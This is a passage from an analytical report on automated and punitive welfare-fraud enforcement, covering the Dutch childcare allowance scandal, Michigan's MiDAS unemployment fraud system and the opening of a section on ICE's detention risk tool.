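In spring 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and health care allowances. The gang had not claimed childcare allowance, but the outcry led to stricter treatment of all benefits. Weekers visited the Benefits department with Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, and told the staff that "enough is enough". He promised the House more checks before payment and warned that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money. Veld set up a special management team on fraud in May, and in June the cabinet created a ministerial committee chaired by the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

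That ministerial committee pressed every department to fight fraud by all available means. In a letter to parliament in late 2013, it softened its tone, stating that deliberate fraud differed from honest error and that penalties should be proportionate. By then the tax authority was fully applying its hard line, and the letter had almost no effect on it. Rutte acknowledged to the 2020 committee that the ministers' emphasis on fraud may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

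### The business case: checks that had to earn back their cost

The business case for benefit fraud became a standing obligation to bring in money, although a business case ordinarily just shows that a plan is worth its cost. The new government had €157 million for stricter checks, and in May 2013 Maarten Camps, a director-general at Social Affairs, urged Veld to spend part of it on benefits as well as on income tax. His ministry suggested a business case that would generate extra money from allowances.

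The Ministry of Finance had prepared one by the end of the summer. It gave the tax authority €25 million a year for checks, of which €16.5 million came from the childcare budget at Social Affairs. From April 2014 the money paid for about 100 full-time staff. In return, the tax authority had to earn back the same sum every year by refusing incorrect claims or recovering incorrect payments. Gerard Blankestijn, then director of Benefits, testified that the contributing ministries wanted to see their money come back, and that he accounted for it in his regular progress reports. The department worked on this basis until 2019.

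This is a plain case of self-funding enforcement, and it led the department to put finding other people's mistakes ahead of finding its own. Agaath Cleyndert took over as director of Benefits in December 2018, and on her second day she had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on checks so that the department could complete the business case. Objections were the main way to get a wrong decision corrected.

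Those responsible denied that the €25 million was meant as a target, or described it as normal practice:

- Weekers said he knew that the business case existed but not how the department would achieve it. He saw nothing wrong with it so long as nobody treated it as a target. If officials had done so, he agreed, it was a perverse incentive.
- Rutte said that business cases were the limit of what he found acceptable and that hard targets were unwise. On hearing the proposals read out, he conceded that they almost sounded like targets, with any shortfall to come from elsewhere in the budget.
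- Blankestijn thought "fraud business case" a badly chosen name, since the revenue came from regular work, such as refusing applicants who did not live in the Netherlands.
- Veld regarded raising revenue through extra checks as a normal activity, and preferred it to dismissing staff when the tax authority took on new tasks.

Blankestijn's point has some merit, because refusing a claim from someone with no entitlement harms nobody and still counts towards the total. But the sum seems to have been more than an estimate, given his own account of the ministries' expectations and the postponement of objections five years later. An advisory committee under J.P.H. Donner, a former minister, called the business case an entirely inappropriate incentive that had led to a form of moral corruption. Even so, €25 million was about 1% of the €2.5 billion that Weekers remembered as the limit for childcare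 allowance, and it mattered much more to the department that had to find it than to the national budget.

### All-or-nothing repayment and the courts

The harm to parents came mainly from a rule the tax authority had adopted four years before the business case. If officials found an error or inconsistency in a parent's file, they set the allowance for the whole year at zero and demanded all of it back, even though the parent had already spent it on childcare. In its written answers, the Dutch House of Representatives' second committee listed mistakes that had led to full repayment, including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate, a missing name or address for a child, a missing parent's signature, and incomplete proof of payment.

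The law did not require the tax authority to set the allowance at zero when parents had not paid their personal contribution. In 2009 the authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, how to handle these cases. The State Advocate recommended lowering the allowance after assessing each case individually, but considered it arguable that the authority could set it at zero. Officials chose the stricter option because they believed they were dealing with fraud. They took it to court to establish a precedent, without putting the choice to ministers, and the Council of State upheld it. The tax authority then extended the rule to administrative errors, and the judges accepted that as well.

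Professor Marseille, a legal expert who testified to the 2020 committee, gave an example of the milder approach. A parent receives €10,000 but cannot prove they paid 10% of the personal contribution, so the tax authority reduces the allowance by 10%. The last row of the table adds the number of such cases needed to recover €25 million.

| | Proportionate repayment | All-or-nothing repayment |
|---|---|---|
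| Allowance for the year | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Amount the parent must repay | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Amount the parent keeps | €9,000 | €0 |
| Cases needed to recover €25 million | 25,000 | 2,500 |

Officials adopted the rule before the business case existed, so the business case cannot explain that decision. It did give them a reason to keep the rule, because a proportionate one would have made the same sum much harder to collect. Yet some of the pressure for leniency came from within the tax authority. Hans Blokpoel, its managing director, testified that the rule was a "major headache" for him and Veld. On the tax side, staff who found a mistake first asked whether it was deliberate and usually just corrected it.

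Weekers nearly softened the rule. In October 2012 Veld warned him that parents in the De Appelbloesem case faced demands about as large as a normal annual salary. Weekers asked for a plan under which they would pay only the missing contributions, and he approved a detailed version on 17 December. Two days later the Council of State ruled in another parent's case that the tax authority had been right to set the allowance at zero. Officials then advised Weekers that he had no legal alternative to full recovery, and he accepted their advice. The demands went out from June 2013.

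A second attempt failed in 2014 and 2015. Tax officials proposed to reclaim only the unpaid contribution, and Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported them. Officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the policy, and Wiebes dropped the proposal. The tax officials' proposal suggests that money was not the tax authority's only concern. The division of power was at least as much of an obstacle as money, because the ministry that wrote the rules did not have to collect the debts.

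Legal experts disagree about how much freedom the tax authority had after it won in court. Marseille believed that the Council of State would have accepted a milder reading if officials had adopted one early, and that officials could in principle have changed course even after the rulings. Professor Zijlstra, who studied the case law for the committee, concluded that the rulings had left almost no legal room for leniency. He thought it conceivable but unlikely that the judges would have changed their minds sooner if the tax authority had asked them to. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the tax authority should have reconsidered first because it could see the consequences better than a court could. The judges reinterpreted the same provisions on 23 October 2019, and the cabinet ended the rule that December.

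Unlike Robodebt's officials, who had avoided a ruling from a higher court, the Dutch tax authority sought one and won. Its victories made an optional policy look like a legal duty and later gave ministers a reason to do nothing.

### The label that closed off repayment plans

Parents who owed money could normally ask for a personal repayment plan. The tax authority set the instalments according to their means and expected no further payments after two years, although for another three years it could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds. It refused such a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from malice or gross negligence. The parent then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month for a debt of €10,000. Parents who could not pay risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home. A finding of malice or gross negligence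 could also exclude parents from debt counselling.

The tax authority applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In 2020, the government checked a random sample of the labels and judged 94% of them unjustified by the standards of that year. Staff had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents why they were labeled. A common reason for the label was that a parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

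An internal memo from February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without individual checks, so that the department could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The 2020 committee learned of the memo only after its last hearing and could not establish what became of it. The proposal would have replaced a judgement about a parent's conduct with a debt threshold. Since the allowance was largest for people on low incomes, the threshold would have affected the poorest parents most often.

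### The 80/20 assumption and the CAF 11 case

In August 2013 the management team on fraud created a unit called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, or CAF, to investigate "facilitators", people who organised or enabled fraud. The unit visited childminders and agencies but could not stop anyone's benefits itself. It passed its recommendations to the Benefits department, which could then act against every parent who used a suspect agency.

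The department's usual method was the "soft stop". It announced that allowances for the whole group would end on a future date, except for parents who proved their entitlement before then. Parents had to supply many documents, and under a policy adopted in 2013 the department sent no reminders. This put the burden of proof on families about whom officials knew only which agency they used. In its weekly reports, the unit assumed that parents were unlikely to have acted in good faith, and one report contained the phrase "Licence to disturb".

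Blokpoel presented an evaluation of the unit in February 2014 and described a typical group of clients as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He later testified that he had no particular evidence for the percentages and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. Veld accepted the approach anyway. The team decided to tell politicians about the problem, but the item stayed on its action list for a long time and then disappeared. Veld said he had told politicians more than once that the innocent would suffer along with the guilty, while Wiebes could not remember hearing of the 80/20 dilemma.

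That month the team also lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from "serious" doubt to "reasonable" doubt. Blankestijn attributed the change to heavy pressure on staff and his own belief that fraud was very widespread.

CAF 11, the eleventh of these cases to carry the unit's name, became the best known. It began with two reports in 2011 from a municipal health service about an agency called Dadim. In late 2013 the unit visited 16 childminders. On 10 April 2014 managers in the Benefits department decided to stop the allowances of around 302 parents. A manager who also worked for the CAF unit issued the order, and the form gave little or no reason for it. Investigators did not inspect Dadim itself until late May. They then discussed the case with the fiscal police and the public prosecutors and concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

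Even if the 80/20 assumption had been right, about 60 of the 302 families would have been innocent. When the suspicion against the Dadim agency collapsed, nobody withdrew the action, and officials kept checking the paperwork of parents who had used the agency for errors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one missing document could cost a family several years of allowance.

Social Affairs planned to use parents' allowances in a similar way. In February 2014 the minister, Lodewijk Asscher, received a proposal to force low-quality childminding agencies out of business. Health inspectors would examine the agencies' quality, and the tax authority would stop the allowances of parents whose records contained errors, cutting off the agencies' income. The ministry already knew that about 80% of agencies often had no timesheets, so it could expect to find many errors. Asscher approved the project. He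 told the committee that he had seen repayment as an unfortunate effect of the system and had not realised that officials would use it as an instrument, "or even almost as a weapon", although the plan had explicitly mentioned this use.

### The risk classification model

Alongside these group investigations, the tax authority used software to choose individual applications for extra checks. A computer system introduced in 2011 had allowed the department to check more applications before payment, and it expanded these checks after the Bulgarian fraud. Staff trained a machine learning system, the risk classification model, on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model learned which combinations of several dozen indicators tended to go with incorrect applications, then selected new applications that fit those patterns. An employee examined each selected file and could ask the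 applicant for more documents.

The model selected applications for checks but did not itself decide that anyone had committed fraud. Because "incorrect" is a much wider category than "fraudulent", a system that learns from incorrect applications will also pick out people who struggle with forms. Being selected would have been a nuisance if the checks had led only to corrections, but all-or-nothing repayment made it dangerous.

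Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 parents, and 10% of each group have an error in their papers. If the tax authority checks 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, it will find 20 errors in the first and 60 in the second. Three times as many families lose a whole year's allowance in the second group as in the first, although the two groups are equally careful.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality in this way from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and that the processing was improper and discriminatory. It reached a similar conclusion about using dual nationality to select people for checks. In the group investigations, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' second committee, officials added names, addresses and in some cases a second nationality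 to reports of suspected fraud, and exchanged the data freely within the tax authority without regard for privacy. MPs asked whether staff had deliberately used nationality to single people out. The committee replied that it had not investigated intentions and could not say.

The model's part in the scandal was therefore serious but limited. It influenced which parents were scrutinised, in a discriminatory way. It had no part in the rule that took away a year's allowance for a small error, and the CAF 11 families came under suspicion through visits to their childminders. However, the two ways of selecting parents may have affected each other. In February 2014 the management team added the CAF files to its sources for selecting people for checks, so an agency's customers could later be selected because the agency had been under suspicion.

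### How the scandal came out

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published an investigation of how the tax authority had treated 232 families in the CAF 11 case. He concluded that it had denied them fair play and taken far too long over their objections, and he recommended compensation. A legal specialist inside the Benefits department had also recommended compensation that March, but the department's managers had rejected the advice. In September, the House asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, and Wiebes answered that there was no evidence of it. He later called this answer "idiotic" while testifying under oath.

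For the next two years officials described CAF 11 as an isolated case. The next state secretary, Menno Snel, accepted this at first. MPs and journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept asking questions, and on 4 June 2019 Snel learned that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. He wanted to compensate them but left the terms to Donner's committee. The 2020 committee found that the obstacle had been the ministry's fear of legal risks and of the expense of setting a precedent for other cases, rather than the immediate cost of paying the CAF 11 parents.

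Donner's committee reported on 14 November 2019 that the group approach in CAF 11 had involved "institutional bias". The committee faulted the way the tax authority worked, so its finding did not depend on proof that particular officials meant harm. By 24 December the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it then counted in the case. Further reports in March 2020 found the same problems well beyond CAF 11, and the cabinet decided to compensate other parents too.

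### What happened and why: the two parliamentary reports

The first committee had less than six months to do its work. Parliament asked it to focus on ministers and the most senior officials between 2013 and late 2019, and excluded the risk profiles and blacklists from its remit. It concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The 2024 committee said the first inquiry had established what happened but not how it could have happened. The 2024 committee held 40 public hearings and examined social security as well as allowances. According to the Dutch cabinet, its investigation covered 1992 to 2021.

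The first committee had also explained why the policy lasted, so the contrast between "what" and "why" is a little overstated. Finance and Social Affairs each treated the problem as the other's responsibility. Complaints reached ministers as single cases, usually described as fraud. Progress reports consisted of large numbers and performance targets, and bad news got stuck among officials in what Weekers and Wiebes called a "layer of loam". These explanations mostly concern poor information and divided responsibility, and a reader could conclude that ministers would have acted if somebody had told them the whole story.

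The second committee put more of the blame on political choices. Governments had cut the budgets of the agencies that pay benefits, believing this would do no harm, and had left the agencies to decide where to make the cuts. Service got worse. The cuts also encouraged the use of business cases, in which money recovered from wrongly paid benefits gave agencies an incentive to look for more fraud, "even where none existed". Complicated laws erased the difference between fraud and mistakes, and MPs and journalists helped drive the harsh policy. On this view, better information would not have been enough, because the people receiving it had asked for a tough approach and were counting on the money it would recover.

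The testimony supports this account well for the years after 2013. Veld preferred extra revenue to dismissals, the ministries wanted their money back, and the department postponed objections to deliver it. The evidence is weaker for the earlier years. The tax authority adopted all-or-nothing repayment in 2009, before the first Rutte government's cuts, in response to suspected fraud. Ministers also felt the financial pressure differently. A 2013 law on benefit fraud was also expected to bring in €25 million a year from childcare allowance, but Asscher testified that he had much bigger problems than that sum. Unemployment was rising at the time, and he worried that too few parents were claiming the allowance. Financial pressure seems to have extended a hard line that began with anger about fraud.

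The second committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place and that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow". It recommended that the Netherlands abolish the benefits system, give people a right to personal contact with the government, and move the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary, away from the body that advises on legislation. The government then in office left the substantive reply to its successor, whose *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024) was sent to parliament that December, more than nine months after the committee's report. The committee had not been asked to examine the compensation scheme, but in April 2024 it told MPs that the scheme was not going well and was causing much discontent and distrust.

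## MiDAS: Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could issue a fraud finding against an unemployed worker, set a penalty of up to four times the money involved, and start seizing the worker's tax refunds and wages without anyone looking at the case. In the Netherlands, an employee at least examined each application that the risk model selected. Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, groups MiDAS with Robodebt and the Dutch scandal as examples of "robo-adjudication".

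The evidence on MiDAS comes from state auditors, court cases and the Unemployment Insurance Agency, which ran the system and later reviewed its own decisions. There was no royal commission or parliamentary inquiry. The available sources are good evidence of how MiDAS worked and how often it was wrong, but much weaker evidence of what senior officials hoped to gain.

### Pressure to find more fraud

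Michigan's unemployment rate rose above 14% during the Great Recession. The state pays benefits from a trust fund financed by employer taxes, and when the fund could not cover the claims, Michigan borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government. Pluta's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* reports that in 2011 the state's auditor general estimated that uncollected overpayments and undetected fraud had cost $260 million. The auditors also pointed to missed cases that would have brought large fines. The agency disputed some of the alleged fraud, but it now had to answer official criticism that it was too lenient.

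Michigan's unemployment agency was already planning to replace its 30-year-old mainframe. The new system, MiDAS, cost $47 million and handled employers' taxes and ordinary benefit payments as well as fraud. Its stated goals included better customer service, more accurate data, stronger privacy and lower operating costs, according to OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

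The most detailed account of how the agency designed the fraud process is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency hired the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions to advise it and manage the project, and the software company FAST Enterprises to build the system. CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it "too punitive on the claimant". It also suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one saying that an overpayment resulted from a mistake.

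CSG's other advice would have protected claimants. It recommended that the questionnaire state plainly that the agency suspected fraud and how much money was at stake. It also recommended that an examiner review each computer-recommended decision, although the examiner would need a manager's approval to reject one. The agency did not follow this advice. Its new form offered multiple-choice answers that MiDAS could process automatically, omitted the facts behind the accusation, and no longer warned people that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. FAST wrote the code, but agency witnesses testified that the agency alone controlled the decision rules.

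### From a mismatch to seized wages

Those rules were "logic trees", sets of if/then steps. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and what a worker had claimed, it issued a questionnaire. People had ten days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion in the same case that MiDAS sometimes sent no questionnaire at all.

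If the claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Replying did not necessarily help. One yes-or-no question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the form did not explain why the agency suspected them, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. Certain other answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant denied intent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* gives an example from a 2016 state audit: the form asked whether people had applied for benefits because they needed the money. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

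MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then issued two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had paid too much, and the other accused the claimant, without giving a reason, of deliberate deception. In an attached list, the agency demanded the overpayment and a penalty of twice that sum, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest, then intercepted federal and state tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

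Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, drew unemployment benefits in the first half of 2013. A former employer said that she had quit, which can disqualify a worker. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. Such neglect is common and is weak evidence of dishonesty, but the agency's rules treated it as sufficient proof of fraud.

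The penalty meant that small reporting problems could seriously harm claimants. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. Because the figures did not match, MiDAS issued a fraud finding, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

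### Averaged wages and missing records

Michigan also averaged wages, much as Australia did. Employers reported wages by quarter, but workers qualified for benefits week by week. If the employer did not answer questions and the claimant had no credible records, CSG advised the agency to spread the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks.

Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and draws $300 a week in benefits for the remaining seven. The employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, an average of $600 a week. If $600 is too much to qualify for benefits, the worker appears to have hidden a job for seven weeks and to owe back the $2,100 in benefits. Michigan's penalty adds $8,400, for a total of $10,500. Robodebt's 10% penalty on the same false debt would have been $210.

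The US Department of Labor later stopped Michigan from using averages to show that someone had worked in a week for which they reported no wages, but the method had already produced thousands of fraud findings.

Another fault probably left MiDAS without records that would have cleared people. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation carried by Government Technology, draws on documents obtained under a freedom of information law. When the agency moved its files from the old mainframe, some data apparently did not transfer and some became corrupted. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate system, so a claimant could fax the right form and still be accused of not providing it.

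Administrative law judges who hear benefit appeals noticed the problem early. In April 2014 one of them threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly reported that he quit his job. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", and the agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud. In July another judge found that MiDAS had failed to read the information in a claimant's file. CSG had reported in May that the documents behind old earnings cases were often no longer available. The agency kept issuing automatic findings for more than a year after these warnings. It later refused to confirm or deny that the import had gone wrong, so nobody knows how many of the false findings it caused.

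### How often MiDAS was wrong

The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS covers only some of its fraud findings. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The agency first reviewed about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, and it reversed 93% of them, or about 20,000. It published the results in December 2016.

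The auditor general had already reported a similar figure for appealed cases in February 2016, when auditors found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this percentage cannot be applied to all findings. Appeals were also slow, and the number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

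In April 2016 the auditors reported that the agency had not properly told people why it was accusing them. It also kept sending notices to addresses after earlier letters sent there had been returned as undeliverable. This weakens any argument that people who did not appeal had accepted their guilt.

In August 2017, the agency finished a larger review of fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results, and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total number of reversals.

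| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The boundary between the first two groups was uncertain. In May 2017 the agency had counted about 28,000 cases with some human involvement, over 5,000 more than in August, so it seems to have reclassified some. The three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in the federal case, show why classification was difficult. A staff member had opened them, and an agency witness testified that an examiner had decided them. But the files carried the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, and the decisions had gone through within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

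Cases with human involvement had a much lower reversal rate, but staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the table does not show how many errors they prevented. Staff had to apply the same logic trees as the computer. Halfway through its review of the partly human cases, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454, and it attributed 72% of those reversals to averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An examiner who followed the agency's policy would have made the same error.

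A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Mendyk, for example, admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. In the averaging cases, the agency usually reversed the finding because the employer would not supply weekly figures, so it could not establish guilt or innocence. The agency had an interest in saying that it had misjudged people's intent rather than whether they owed money, and no outside body has published a check of every file. But even by the agency's own account, it had penalised tens of thousands of people for fraud it could not support.

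### Refunds and the end of automatic findings

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and staff made every fraud decision after that. In 2017 it settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit against its officials, by agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. A new state law also required a person to verify any finding of fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had to move to "special projects" in January 2017.

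By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Many people whose findings it reversed received nothing because it had never collected any money from them. It owed refunds in only 13% of the partly human cases it had reversed by May. Even unpaid debts could do harm, however. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy, and the agency opposed cancelling her debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. Some people faced criminal charges. In Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud*, Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who brought a class action, described clients who had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they had not committed.

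### The penalty fund: motive or incentive?

Penalties and interest went into a special fund, separate from the trust fund that pays benefits. The special fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in late 2016. The legislature took $10 million from it that year to help balance the state budget, and according to MIRS, the 2017 budget used another $68 million.

This gave the state a clear incentive to issue penalties and withdraw them slowly. That incentive, CSG's complaint about reluctant staff, and the year of ignored warnings together make a financial motive plausible.

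The record does not prove that motive. Nothing like the Dutch business case, which obliged officials to recover a set sum, has come to light in Michigan. The fund's growth is also a poor measure of false penalties, because the starting figure dates from two years before MiDAS and the fund included penalties from people who had committed fraud. The legislature, not the agency, had written the fourfold penalty into law. In January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017), the head of the agency's parent body said she could not lower it alone but would ask lawmakers for something more reasonable. The 2011 audit also gave officials a reason other than filling the fund to pursue fraud.

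The legislature's conduct is mixed evidence of a financial motive. In late 2016 it passed the law against automatic findings and, at about the same time, took the $10 million, so it was willing to give up a source of income while spending the money already collected from it. The simplest explanation for MiDAS is that the agency wanted to look effective against fraud at low cost, and that the money made the results look like success. Showing more than that would require internal correspondence about the fund.

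The agency always meant MiDAS to detect fraud, so any repurposing lay in how it used discrepancies. Staff had once responded to a discrepancy by asking whether someone had made a mistake, but under MiDAS it led by default to a finding of intent. Staff also lost the override that some had used to spare people a harsh penalty.

### Bauserman and Cahoo: suing the state and suing its officials

Two lawsuits tested whether people could get compensation beyond refunds. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts, Grant Bauserman and two other claimants argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The agency replied that they could not sue the state for damages under Michigan's constitution.

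The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", as quoted in the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court allowed two exceptions, making damages unavailable if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

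The ruling allowed about 40,000 workers to seek damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The state settled that autumn for $20 million, Bridge Michigan reported, and the case never reached a trial on what the agency had done. The settlement comes to about $500 per worker before legal fees.

Cahoo's federal case was against individual officials and the contractors. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that stopping someone's benefits without prior notice and a hearing would violate a clearly established right, whether or not a computer made the decision. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud. But it refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left four individual claims.

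In its 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the appeals court rejected those four claims against the last two officials. American law shields officials from personal liability unless earlier cases had made clear that their conduct was unlawful. The four plaintiffs had all stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS accused them, and the state took their money months or years after sending the notices. The judges found no precedent clearly establishing that notices of this kind were unlawful when several levels of appeal were available before the state took any money. They expressly did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

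Searching years of old records made people likely to miss an accusation, because they had stopped checking their accounts. Under the decision, it also weakened their legal case, because they had no current benefits for the state to cut off.

### The opposite failure in 2020

In the spring of 2020, the pressure on the agency reversed. The pandemic pushed Michigan's unemployment rate to 22.7%, and at the peak, people filed 77 times as many claims as in a normal week. Politicians from both parties urged the agency to pay quickly.

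In *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), its response to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it moved its entire investigations division to other work on 28 March. The agency also reported that from 5 April to 19 May, a programming error allowed people to receive a first payment before the screening software, Fraud Manager, had checked their claim. Bridge Michigan, reporting on an earlier audit, wrote that the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to process claims faster. Moving the investigators was certainly deliberate, while the agency attributes the programming error to a developer.

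The losses were far larger than any sum connected with the earlier false accusations. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that about $2.8 billion went to likely impostors and another $5.7 billion to claims that probably involved deliberate misrepresentation. The auditor general put payments to ineligible or potentially ineligible people at $10.2 billion, about a quarter of the $40 billion that Michigan paid out. That figure includes more than fraud, since many people had applied in good faith while the eligibility rules kept changing. In July 2021 the agency told about 700,000 of them that it had to check their claims again, and it later excused many from repaying.

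Critics of automated fraud detection have to take this seriously, because weak controls also hurt honest claimants when the state later demands repayment. But MiDAS's automatic fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 would have done little to prevent the losses, because they came long after the state had paid the claimants, and penalties do little to deter a criminal using a stolen identity. In 2020, the check before the first payment failed. By the agency's account, more than 99% of the impostor fraud occurred in the first 90 days of the pandemic.

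Enforcement then rose again. The agency imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties in 2018, $3.9 million in 2022 and $12.5 million in the first part of 2023. In December 2023, auditors reported that the agency had set penalties too low in about half of cases and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency said this was because MiDAS could not apply the penalties to most issues specific to the federal pandemic programmes. The agency had also paused collecting pandemic overpayments under a court order, and resumed in 2025, according to Michigan Business Network's *UIA’s 2025 Annual Report Highlights Progress*.

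### The replacement in 2026

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. The new system, MiUI, was due in 2025 but launched in two stages in 2026, for employers' taxes on 23 February and for benefits on 9 November, according to the agency's *General MiUI Questions*. The agency promises plainer letters and links to other databases that will "accurately identify fraudulent claims". *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials intend to automate routine steps so that staff can spend more time on complicated cases. People can no longer file a new claim by phone.

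In October 2026, Michigan and 13 other states sued the US Department of Labor for taking back several million dollars meant for improving their unemployment systems, according to Hedin (2026), in *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*.

MiUI still sends questionnaires. Claimants must now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks, and the change may make some confirmations look late. The agency has asked anyone who receives a questionnaire about this to answer promptly. It has promised to review each case individually and expects to find that most claimants were on time or had a good reason for the delay, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026).

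## The US immigration risk tool that stopped recommending release

Unlike MiDAS, which made fraud findings without human review, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, had an officer and a supervisor involved in every detention decision. ICE still changed the results by editing its Risk Classification Assessment. This software rates how dangerous an arrested immigrant is and how likely they are to abscond, then recommends what to do with them. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" from its possible recommendations.

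In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring rules from more than 1,700 pages of government documents. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), first said it had no such records and released them only after a lawsuit. Evans runs a legal clinic for immigrants and the article is openly hostile to mass detention, but the scoring tables are the agency's own.

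### Why ICE built the tool

Immigration detention is a civil measure, so the government may hold people to make sure they attend their hearings or to protect the public, but not to punish them. By 2009 critics inside and outside the government were complaining that it had become indistinguishable from prison. ICE tested the new tool in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013, for some 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Officials promised more consistent decisions across ICE's 24 field offices and less detention of people who were ill, pregnant or caring for children. Advocates for immigrants hoped it would show how few people needed to be detained.

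According to an early guide for staff, ICE also developed the tool to support its enforcement priorities. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2017) describes a 2010 memo that ranked people with criminal convictions first, then recent illegal entrants, then people with earlier removal orders. The two aims could conflict, because someone who has just crossed the border may be a priority for deportation without being dangerous or likely to disappear.

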